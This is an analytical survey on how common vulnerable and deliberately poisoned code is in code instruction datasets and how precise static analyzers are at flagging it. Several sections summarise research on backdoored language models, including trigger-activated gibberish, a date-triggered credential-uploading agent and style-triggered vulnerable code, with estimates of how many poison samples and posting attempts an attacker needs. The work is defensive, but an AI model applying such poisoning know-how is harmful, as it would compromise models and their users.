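LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of a million real conversations between people and language models. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 of these conversations as instruction data to train general-purpose models. The requests come from ordinary users, so nobody selected them to provoke a vulnerability.

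In *SOSecure*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025) ran Bandit and CodeQL on the code from the 31,008 conversations that consisted of one exchange with a single block of Python. They kept the 2,809 samples (9.1%) that both tools flagged as vulnerable.

That is about twice the 4% estimate, but it may include many minor findings. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn then kept only samples with a CWE for which CodeQL supplies a standard query, which left 240. It is unclear what CodeQL had reported in the other 2,569. If only the 240 count as security problems, the rate is 0.8%.

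The 240 are also very similar. In 188 of them the weakness was code injection (CWE-94), often in a small web application that starts Flask, a Python web framework, with `debug=True`. Debug mode is dangerous on a public site because it can let a visitor run code on the server, but it is normal on a programmer's own computer. A chatbot's answer rarely shows where the code will run, so a strict reviewer would count all of these as vulnerable, while a lenient one might count very few.

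Requiring two tools to agree may also miss real flaws. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1,560 deliberately vulnerable programs, and CodeQL and SonarQube jointly confirmed only 475 (30%). Some of the rest may have been secure by accident, because models do not always write the flaw they are asked for. Others probably had flaws that one tool missed. The true rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M could therefore be higher than 9.1%.

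A lower figure comes from *ProSec* (2024), a method for training models to write safer code. The paper reports that about 0.7% of samples in the coding part of Infinity-Instruct, a large public instruction set, trigger a CWE. This may not be the rate for the dataset's own solutions, because the paper's breakdown by weakness counts flaws in code that the model being trained wrote for the same tasks. The figure still suggests that ordinary instructions rarely lead to code that an analyzer flags.

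Based on these results, 4% is a reasonable middle estimate for the share of vulnerable code in a general synthetic set, though 1% is more likely if the set is mostly programming puzzles. The share that a scanner flags may differ.

### Whether model-written data is worse than repository code

*ProSec* also argues, without measuring it, that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they commit code. A synthetic dataset doesn't get this filtering, because the teacher model's first working answer is added directly. If the argument is right, synthetic data should contain more vulnerable code than functions taken from GitHub.

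The frequency of insecure code in model-written solutions is hard to measure, because the commit history doesn't record a flaw that somebody removes before committing. The rarity of security fixes in project histories is only weak evidence that fixes go unrecorded. He, Vero and colleagues searched 145 million commits for vulnerability fixes and could verify only 1,211, but their filters passed just 150,000 commits, and CodeQL could analyze the code for only 25,000 of those.

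Research on AI-written code in real projects gives the argument some support. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traces such code through commits to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It describes human programmers as security gatekeepers and reports that flaws introduced by AI last longer and spread further when review is shallow. Some families of weakness were more common in AI-written code than in human-written code.

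Fu and colleagues (2023), cited by Sajadi and colleagues, found that 32.8% of Python snippets and 24.5% of JavaScript snippets written by Copilot were vulnerable. That is far above the 1% to 6% that Semgrep and Bandit flag in documented Python functions, but the samples are hard to compare. Researchers first have to find code that an AI wrote, often by searching for comments that credit a tool. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found 82,413 candidate files this way, and warns that the search finds only code from developers who acknowledge the help. Those developers, and the projects where they leave such comments, may not be typical.

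A fairer comparison would match AI-written code with similar human-written code, as *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) does. Even then, repositories contain only the AI-written code that programmers chose to accept. If programmers reject the worst answers, the rate of insecure code in repositories will understate the rate in a synthetic dataset, where nobody rejects those answers.

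In one case, the same analyzer, Bandit, has scanned both kinds of code. Bandit and CodeQL flagged the same 9.1% of samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so Bandit's own rate is at least 9.1%. That is higher than the 6.1% that Xia and Alalfi found for GitHub functions, which fits the argument in *ProSec*, but the samples differ in size and content. A chatbot's answer is often a complete script, with import statements and a line that starts the program. Bandit checks for imports of some risky modules and for Flask's debug mode. A single function from a repository usually contains neither, which could account for the whole difference.

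Fine-tuning experiments indirectly test whether model-written solutions are less secure than human-written code. Base models learn mainly from human-written code, so fine-tuning them on much less secure solutions should make their code less secure. He, Vero and colleagues fine-tuned three coding models on 33,000 samples from Evol-Instruct and tested them on 60 tasks where vulnerabilities are likely. The share of secure programs rose by 7 to 10 percentage points for all three models. For the smallest, it rose from 55.6% to 62.9%.

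Mou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on Code Alpaca and got mixed results. On the 54 programs from Pearce and colleagues, the secure share fell from 42.6% to 40.7%, a difference of one program. On their own 270 harder programs it fell from 59% to 50%, but on CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark, it rose from 23% to 29%. They conclude that code data without a strict security review may make a model less secure. The fall on the 270 programs is large enough to take seriously, but flaws in Code Alpaca are only one possible cause. The model's success rate at repairing vulnerable code also fell, from 43% to 6%, which looks more like a general loss of ability than an effect of training on insecure examples.

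The argument is plausible, but the evidence does not show that model-written data is worse overall. The two kinds of data probably differ more in which flaws they contain. If Veracode's SQL results carry over to instruction data, a teacher model asked for `get_user` will usually use a placeholder in the query. SQL injection would then be uncommon in a synthetic set, while careless logging and unescaped web output would be common.

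Flaws in synthetic data are also likely to repeat. *AI Code in the Wild* reports nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and attributes them to shared models. The many cases of code injection in the LMSYS sample also suggest repetition. A single teacher model could put the same mistake into hundreds of solutions, so matching flaws on that scale in model-written data don't necessarily indicate an attacker, though it would be reasonable to suspect one.

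## How rare deliberate poison is

The worked dataset contains 250 poisoned pairs because we assumed them. Someone who scans a real dataset doesn't know whether it contains any, and published figures on the amount of poison can refer to three different quantities:

- the chance that anyone poisoned the dataset at all
- the poisoning rate, if someone did
- the number of poisoned samples an attack needs in order to work

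The first two multiply into the base rate that a scanner should expect:

expected base rate = chance that the dataset contains poison × poisoning rate if it does

If one in every 100 datasets like the one in the worked example contains poison, the chance that a random pair from a random dataset is poison is 1% × 0.25% = 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. But all 250 poison pairs are in the same dataset, so confirming one planted pair raises the estimate for the other pairs in its dataset from one in 40,000 to about one in 400.

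The number of samples an attack needs limits how low the poisoning rate can go. If an attack needs 250 samples regardless of dataset size, its poisoning rate is 1.25% in a set of 20,000 pairs, 0.25% in the worked dataset and 0.005% in the 5 million samples of OpenCodeInstruct. Larger sets are then no harder to attack, and the poison in them is harder to find. If an attack instead needs a fixed share, say 1%, the attacker has to supply 200 pairs for the smallest of these sets and 50,000 for the largest, so larger sets are harder to attack.

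### Counts from experiments

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The best evidence suggests that poisoning a model at this stage takes a fixed number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is standard. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

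The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

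Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. With the number of poisoned samples held fixed, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the attack's success rate.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that completes software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date was in 2026, the poisoned model added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and counted the attack as installed if the extra command appeared in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when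 poison made up almost half of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did.

The threshold of 750 poisoned examples is uncertain. Near it, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so an attacker content with partial success might need fewer examples. The clean data also ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so any run with 750 poisoned examples was at least 19% poison. Such runs provide little evidence about a dataset where poison is a fraction of 1%. Souly and colleagues tested a wider range, which is better evidence for the claim that the share of poison doesn't matter in fine-tuning.

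Clean data did affect how easy the attacks were to detect. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully attacked models also issued the malicious command without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. The models were small and most of the planted traits were harmless, such as a preference for owls, but the result is a reason not to rely on dilution as a defence.

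### Why the counts don't carry over to vulnerable code

The gibberish and credential attacks both depend on a trigger. Clean samples don't contain it, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently, which is probably why adding clean data has so little effect. Clean data can counteract poison that has no trigger. If an attacker plants the string-built version of `get_user`, every innocent pair that uses a placeholder trains the model to do the opposite.

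The share of poison among similar tasks may then matter more than either the total count or the overall share. If 1,000 pairs in the worked dataset concern database queries, the 250 planted ones are a quarter of them. In a dataset ten times as large with the same mix of tasks, 250 planted pairs would be about 2.5% of the database pairs. Innocent mistakes complicate this, because insecure code written by accident for the same tasks already pushes the model in the attacker's direction. None of the experiments above tested these possibilities.

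The model also has to learn a different kind of behaviour. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, and the upload command was always the same string, but a vulnerable solution has to fit the function around it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same doubt about secretly sending out data, and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones.

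A newer experiment suggests that the count can rise steeply. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the models' pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to operate a command line. The poison was meant to make the model download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

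The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with a rare-string trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the earlier number. A comparable run with 200 times as much poison, or 0.1% of the training text, reached 20%. Three runs at that poisoning rate averaged 10.5%, and a different trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, raised the average to 92.7%.

The comparison with Souly and colleagues is imperfect. The 2,500 documents were short, so they totaled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The poison also had to survive several later stages of training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Still, roughly the same amount of poisoned text produced a reliable attack in the gibberish experiment and a very weak one with the 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues say that vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase are untested in their setting.

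The largest counts come from attacks on code itself. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write vulnerable code when the prompt followed a particular formatting style. Their training sets ranged from 13,638 samples for SQL injection to 32,706 for cross-site scripting. These totals include clean counterparts, and the researchers aimed for a strong attack rather than the fewest samples that would work. The most successful model wrote vulnerable code in 95% of triggered cases.

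An attacker who uses sets of this size has to train the model and publish it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls this "model poisoning" and uses "data poisoning" only when the attacker just supplies data and the victim trains the model. The credential attack is also model poisoning. Someone scanning a dataset faces the weaker, data-only attacker, who can't choose how much clean data surrounds the poison, so the figure of 750 may well be too low.

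The number of triggerless vulnerable pairs needed to poison a dataset of 100,000 pairs is unknown. It could plausibly be a few hundred on one narrow task, or several thousand.

### What studies assume and what a contributor could supply

Researchers who attack code models usually report the share of training data they poison. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, fine-tuned code models with poisoning rates between 1% and 5%, both with and without triggers. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) uses 1%. *Train in Vain*, which presents a scheme to protect a dataset from unauthorised training, uses rates from 1% to 100%. At 1%, one model lost almost all the benefit of fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence about planting a specific flaw. Tests of poison detectors use rates up to 20%.

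The lowest figure in this group is about 0.1%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that this is enough to compromise a code model, but does not measure it.

The table converts these rates into numbers of samples.

| Source | Poisoning rate | Samples in the worked dataset | Samples in OpenCodeInstruct |
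|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, citing earlier work | About 0.1% | 100 | 5,000 |
| Worked dataset (assumed) | 0.25% | 250 | 12,500 |
| *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* | 1% | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Yan and colleagues | 1% to 5% | 1,000 to 5,000 | 50,000 to 250,000 |
| Improta's Semgrep test | 5% | 5,000 | 250,000 |

The high rates are practical because they give experiments enough poisoned samples to test a detector. At 0.25%, Improta's 1,200 samples would have contained three poisoned ones, too few to estimate a detector's recall. But an attacker may not be able to reach the rates used in these experiments.

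How much of the data an attacker could poison depends on how the builder collects it. If the builder accepts submissions directly, an attacker needs only 250 submissions to place 250 pairs in a set of 100,000, which one person could manage. If the builder draws a random sample from a public source, the attacker doesn't know which items will be chosen, so they would have to poison about 0.25% of the whole source to get the same result.

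For the 44,966 Python answers that Rahman and colleagues collected, 0.25% is 112 answers, which a single account could still post, while 5% is about 2,250. For the 73 million Python functions that Improta and colleagues extracted from The Stack, 0.25% is about 180,000 functions. A single account could therefore poison a small forum collection at the lower rate, but an outsider would need to do a great deal of work to poison a random sample of GitHub.

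Filtering changes these numbers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attempt to post a comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting it into pretraining data. This is the product of the share of pages with comments (3.4%), the chance that text extraction keeps the comment (71.9%) and the chance that the page passes the quality filters (5.5%). To get 250 documents into the data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They simulated the insertions instead of posting anything.

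Few builders of code instruction sets use web comments, but the same multiplication works for other sources. Of the 73 million functions from The Stack, 5.5 million (7.5%) passed filtering. Filtering would change the poisoning rate only if planted functions passed at a different rate from the rest, and there is no obvious reason why filters for length and description quality would cause that.

Synthetic datasets are harder to poison because a contributor can't add solutions to them directly. The attacker would have to plant flaws in the seeds and hope that the teacher model copies them. Graf and colleagues tested something similar with ordinary text. When a model rewrote the documents, gibberish and other unnatural strings disappeared, but the meaning of about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. A vulnerable function reads like normal code, so it may survive rewriting as most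 of the false claims did, but Graf and colleagues didn't test this with code.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There appears to be no published, confirmed case of someone planting vulnerable solutions in a public code instruction dataset. One warning, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Such warnings don't establish how often poisoning happens. The closest real cases each lack at least one element of a confirmed case.

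The most relevant case involves fraud. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user asked for a script to trade cryptocurrency and got code that sent the private key of their wallet to a scam website. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. According to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other developer sites. They meant it to look legitimate and to be found by people or AI systems. It is hard to say how much they cared about training data in particular.

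Chen and colleagues then wrote ordinary-sounding programming requests based on known scam pages and gave them to four widely used models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting code contained a malicious web address. This is good evidence that planted material in public sources reaches models and reappears in the code they write. The percentage describes the models' answers to requests built around scam topics, so it is not a rate of poisoning in their training data. Scam addresses are also easier to recognise than planted vulnerabilities, because blocklists of them exist.

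Some people poison code openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, a campaign that Futurism reported on in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement with similar aims. This material counts as poison because the intent is clear, but it is not known how much of it has entered any dataset. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for internet forums, by default lists the poisoned pages in the file that tells crawlers what to skip, so only crawlers that ignore the file will collect them.

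Attackers can also plant code on GitHub at scale. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) reports that a campaign linked to North Korea put malware into at least 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts. Planting the 180,000 functions mentioned above in that many repositories would take about 24 per repository. But the malware targets developers' machines, not models, so it isn't poison in the sense used here, even if some of it ends up in training data.

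The malware in that campaign rewrites the developer's existing commits and keeps the original author, message and date. Provenance records can therefore list an innocent person as the contributor of a sample.

### What the missing cases show, and an estimate

How much to conclude from the lack of confirmed cases depends on how likely someone would have been to notice one. Suppose people have used n datasets, nobody has reported poison in any of them, and d is the chance that poison in a dataset would have come to light. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of datasets that contain poison:

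upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

For 100 datasets, the limit is 3% if every case of poisoning would be discovered. If only one case in ten would be discovered, the limit is 30%, and if only one in 33 would, it is about 100%, which rules out nothing.

For triggerless vulnerable code, d is probably low, because a reviewer who takes a planted query for an honest mistake has no reason to report an attack. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted code got past five static analyzers and human reviewers. Few people have looked, judging by the lack of published security scans.

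The lack of reports is stronger evidence about crude attacks. People would have had a fair chance of noticing hundreds of samples with the same odd trigger word, or a popular dataset that made every model trained on it write the same strange flaw. Conspicuous poisoning of well-known code datasets is therefore probably uncommon.

Protesters and thieves have already planted harmful material where models may learn from it. But an attacker who wants access to computers has less reason to do this, because other methods are faster and more certain, as the malware campaign shows. Poisoning depends on a developer picking up the right samples, training on them and shipping the model's code.

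A defensible but unmeasured guess is that a public dataset with solutions from strangers has a 1% chance of containing an attack of this kind. The evidence is also consistent with 0.1% or 10%. The lower end seems more sensible for a dataset whose builder generated every solution with a trusted model. The table shows the expected base rate for each combination.

| Chance that the dataset contains poison | Poisoning rate 0.25% | Poisoning rate 1% | Poisoning rate 5% |
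|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Even the highest of these rates, one in 200, is a tenth of the rate in Improta's test. The worked dataset's rate, one in 400, also favors the scanner because it is based on the assumption that an attack happened.

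## How precise static analyzers are at finding vulnerable code

Flagging an accidental vulnerability is correct when the goal is to find vulnerable code of any origin, so this task is much easier than finding poisoned samples. Published precision figures still range from 96% down to what choosing samples at random would achieve. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count as vulnerable and in how common vulnerable code was in their tests.

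### An early success

The best-known favourable result is for Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which has about 189 rules, some written for Semgrep and others as plain text patterns, covering 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. In *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%.

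In that study, the detector flagged the models' code as insecure in about 30% of tests. If its precision and recall hold for all the tests, the correction formula used above for Android snippets gives a true base rate of about 36%. The false positive rate would then be just under 2%, which would make the detector very useful for filtering.

However, the test favoured the detector. Meta ran it over open-source code and built the prompts from its matches, using either the ten lines before a match or an instruction that a model wrote from the code. Meta therefore asked the models for the kinds of code that the detector's rules describe.

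The detector also looks for insecure practices, which are not always exploitable vulnerabilities. For example, calling `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits, is a risky practice even in a program where the text always fits. A pattern matcher will rarely be wrong about whether code calls a certain function.

### Flags compared with attacks

A stricter test is whether flagged programs can actually be attacked. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks and scanned the results with Semgrep and Bandit. They judged security without using either analyzer:

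- **BaxBench** consists of web server applications. A program counts as insecure if at least one real attack on the running server succeeds.
- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks with security tests. Many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the code.
- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, chosen partly because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. A language model judges security, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of two experts.

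The table covers the programs that worked, for the two larger models. The false positive rates follow from the other columns.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure (base rate) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 36% |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 31% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2% |
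| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 6% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71% |

The 80% precision in the fourth row is no better than chance. The analyzers flagged 15 of the 280 programs, and 12 of those were insecure. Of all 280 programs, 227 (81%) were insecure, so a random pick of 15 would also include about 12 insecure ones on average.

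The general relationship is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

If an analyzer flags secure and insecure programs equally often, its recall equals its false positive rate, and its precision equals the base rate. A flag is evidence of a vulnerability only if the analyzer flags insecure programs more often than secure ones. Among DeepSeek's BaxBench programs, the analyzer flagged the exploitable ones slightly less often than the others, at 22 of 68 (32%) versus 35 of 98 (36%).

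The test set in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) is an extreme case. It contains only vulnerable functions, so any detector that flags anything has 100% precision on it, as the paper points out. Low precision can also be a good result. If 1% of all samples are vulnerable and 10% of the flagged ones are, a flagged sample is ten times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random.

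Some of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. DeepSeek's apparent gain on SecEvalPlus, 75% against a base rate of 62%, comes from only 12 flagged programs. The BaxBench result is based on 57, many of them repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The tests can also miss vulnerabilities, so some flags counted as false may have been correct.

The low recall on SecEvalPlus is much clearer. Across all three models, the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs, so removing every flagged program would have left at least 94% of the insecure ones.

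### Flags compared with hand labels

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human labels on 1,080 Python samples. GPT-4o wrote ten solutions for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code. Each task was designed to test one CWE. The human reviewers checked only for that weakness and found it in 39% of the samples.

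| Tool | Precision | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 52% | 54% | 32% |
| CodeQL | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Both tools agree | 76% | 30% | 6% |

These flags are better than chance, since every precision figure is above the 39% base rate. CodeQL's results are also similar to those in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), which reports an average precision of 62.5% and a recall of 28.4% for CodeQL.

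Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, almost the same as the reviewers' 61%. The totals are close because Semgrep missed about 194 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones, so its errors nearly cancelled out. An analyzer can therefore accurately estimate how much vulnerable code a dataset contains even if it is unreliable for deciding which samples to remove.

CodeQL flagged only 20% of the samples as vulnerable, far below the true rate of 39%. The same correction formula turns the 20% into 39%, but this is expected because the precision and recall it uses were measured on the same samples. On a new dataset, the correction will be less accurate the more the code differs from these samples.

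Firouzi and Ghafari also report that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the table, which implies about 63% and 68%. Either way, calling every sample secure would have matched 61% of the labels, so neither tool's accuracy is impressive.

The labels may understate the tools' precision. Both tools often reported weaknesses other than the one a task was designed to test, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. If those reports counted as flags, some of the flags counted as false may have been correct.

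Improta and colleagues manually checked 400 Semgrep issues and judged 97.75% of them genuine, which seems to contradict these results. Their two reviewers disagreed on only 2.25% of the issues.

Most of those issues didn't concern security, and many were easy to verify. But even if all nine errors were among the 80 or so security issues, the precision for those would still be 89%, far above the 52% in Firouzi and Ghafari's test.

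Differences in what counts as a "genuine" vulnerability probably explain much of the remaining gap. In one of Improta and colleagues' examples, a model has to write a function that creates a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number. The solution uses MD5, a hash function that is unsafe for signatures, and Semgrep flags it as a broken cryptographic algorithm. The rule matched correctly, but if the hash only labels a car advertisement, there may be nothing to attack.

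### A detector that did much worse the second time

Repeating a study may not reproduce its published precision figure. DICOS, which looks for insecure Stack Overflow posts, compares the first and latest versions of a post for changes in security-sensitive function calls, security-related words and the order in which the code runs. It counts a post as insecure if it finds at least two of these kinds of change, since they suggest that somebody has fixed a flaw.

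DICOS had a reported precision of 91% and recall of 93% on data from December 2020. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the tool on data from June 2022, reviewers judged only 194 of 1,788 flagged posts to be insecure, a precision of 11%. Recall was still 87%.

Changes in Stack Overflow's code probably don't explain the whole fall in precision, although Jallow and Bugiel attribute it to them. A precision of 91% on the original 12,458 flagged posts implies about 11,300 insecure ones, while 11% on the 30,343 posts flagged later implies only about 3,300. The archive had grown in the meantime, and later edits seem unlikely to have fixed 8,000 posts.

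The software or the reviewers' standards must have differed as well. Jallow and Bugiel had to fix several bugs in DICOS, and their version flagged 26,550 posts in the original data, more than twice the published number. The DICOS developers did not respond to their questions about the difference. The second group of reviewers may also have been stricter.

The stable recall depends on how many unflagged posts the reviewers read. Three quarters of the posts they checked were flagged, compared with 2.9% of the whole collection. Of the 596 unflagged posts with a verdict, 29 (about 5%) were insecure. If that share held for the roughly one million unflagged posts, DICOS would have missed about 49,000 insecure posts and found 3,300, a recall of about 6%. This estimate is rough because the unflagged posts in the check were not a random sample, but recall for the whole collection is clearly not 87%.

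DICOS can't scan instruction pairs because they have no edit history, but the same recall problem applies to any scan of a large dataset. If even a small share of the unflagged samples is vulnerable, those missed samples can outnumber everything the scanner finds.

### Missing context

Analyzers tend to over-report because they are designed to avoid missing flaws. *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains that they often assume a program can take every path through its code, and flag any route by which untrusted input might reach a dangerous operation. In one of its examples, the analyzer can't determine what a program does to a list, so it reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

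Even a perfect analyzer often couldn't tell whether a function is vulnerable from that function alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 300 functions that three popular research datasets list as vulnerable. The datasets take their functions from security fixes in real projects, mostly in C and C++. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions and the fixes, and concluded that 151 of the functions were vulnerable.

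For all 151 functions, a reader needed information from outside the function to know whether it was vulnerable. One function divides by a number it receives from its caller and crashes if the number is zero. Whether it can crash depends on whether its callers check for zero first. In most of the other cases, the answer depended on the function's arguments or on another function it called.

The same uncertainty applies to functions that look safe, because many would be vulnerable if other code in the program called them unsafely. For this reason, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) calls the flaws it finds in single functions "potential" vulnerabilities.

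In a real project, a reviewer can look up the callers, but an instruction pair like the string-built `get_user` usually has none.

For training data, a better standard may be whether a solution shows a practice that would be unsafe with untrusted input, because a model that learns to build queries from strings will also do so in programs that take untrusted input. By that standard, the flag on `get_user` is correct, and the figures above 90% from Meta and from Improta and colleagues are more relevant. The BaxBench results are more relevant if the standard is a successful attack. A builder has to choose between these standards before measuring an analyzer's precision.

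### Rules that conflict with the task

Some flags are false because the task requires something that a rule warns against. BaxBench tests each server from outside its container, so the specification requires the program to listen on 0.0.0.0, which lets other machines connect. A Semgrep rule warns against this address, and its alert was the most frequent on the benchmark. Semgrep flagged 34.1% of all applications DeepSeek wrote, while Bandit flagged 0.8%. This one rule may therefore account for much of the poor result for BaxBench.

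Another rule flags web requests to addresses determined at runtime. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches whatever page the user names, so the rule will flag every straightforward solution to them.

Such conflicts are likely in instruction data too, since people ask for servers that colleagues can reach and scripts that download a given page. The task in each pair shows what the user wanted, but Semgrep and Bandit analyze only the code. A builder can reduce the problem by first reviewing the rules that flag code most often and switching off those that mostly flag behavior the tasks request.

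Having a model repair flagged solutions instead of deleting them can break working code. Lunghi and colleagues showed the alerts to models while they were writing code and told them to put the task first if the two conflicted. In 79 of 83 cases where the 0.0.0.0 rule had flagged a working program, the model still removed the required address. A server changed this way typically accepts connections only from its own machine, so it would pass a new scan but no longer do what the instruction asks.

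### Experts who disagree

Precision also depends on who decides which flags are correct. To check the language model that judged RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, to label the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on only 33, with a Cohen's kappa (the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of 0.36.

The two engineers differed mostly in strictness. One called 20 of the 50 programs insecure, and the other called 33. The analyzers flag most RiskyPy programs, secure or not, so their precision there would be close to the base rate of programs labeled insecure. That would be roughly 40% by the lenient engineer's labels and 66% by the strict one's.

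Reviewers agree more when the question is narrower. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each sample and reached a kappa of 0.94. Risse and colleagues' two reviewers had the fix for each function, and often a public report of the vulnerability. They agreed on 82% of functions, a kappa of 0.64. Lunghi and colleagues' engineers had to answer a much more open question, whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

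Anyone who checks a sample of flags should therefore write down what counts as vulnerable, preferably for each rule, and have a second person label some of the same samples. A measured precision of 60% is unreliable if two careful reviewers would put it at 40% and 66%.

### Language models as detectors

A language model might avoid some of these errors because it can read the task as well as the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single functions, using 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 benign counterparts. The models did poorly when asked neutrally whether the code was safe or vulnerable, with precision between 49% and 54% against a base rate of 50%.

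GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the vulnerable functions but also 86% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% and 63%, respectively. Both models were slightly better than chance, but neither would be much use for deciding which samples to keep.

This test was hard because each benign function closely resembles a vulnerable one, and the information that separates them may lie outside the function. The models also had to answer from one prompt, with at most ten words of explanation. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, so poor results on isolated functions don't mean models can't find real flaws. Newer models may also do better on the same test.

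Other studies also found many false alarms. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two small models had high recall but low precision on 2,740 Java samples. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports relatively high false positive rates even for detectors that work on whole projects, so more context doesn't automatically solve the problem.

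### From benchmarks to an instruction dataset

None of these precision figures applies directly to a general instruction dataset. Nearly all the test samples deal with security, so the analyzers had to separate good security code from bad. In a general dataset, most solutions contain little that a security rule could match, so flags are more informative across the whole dataset than within a benchmark.

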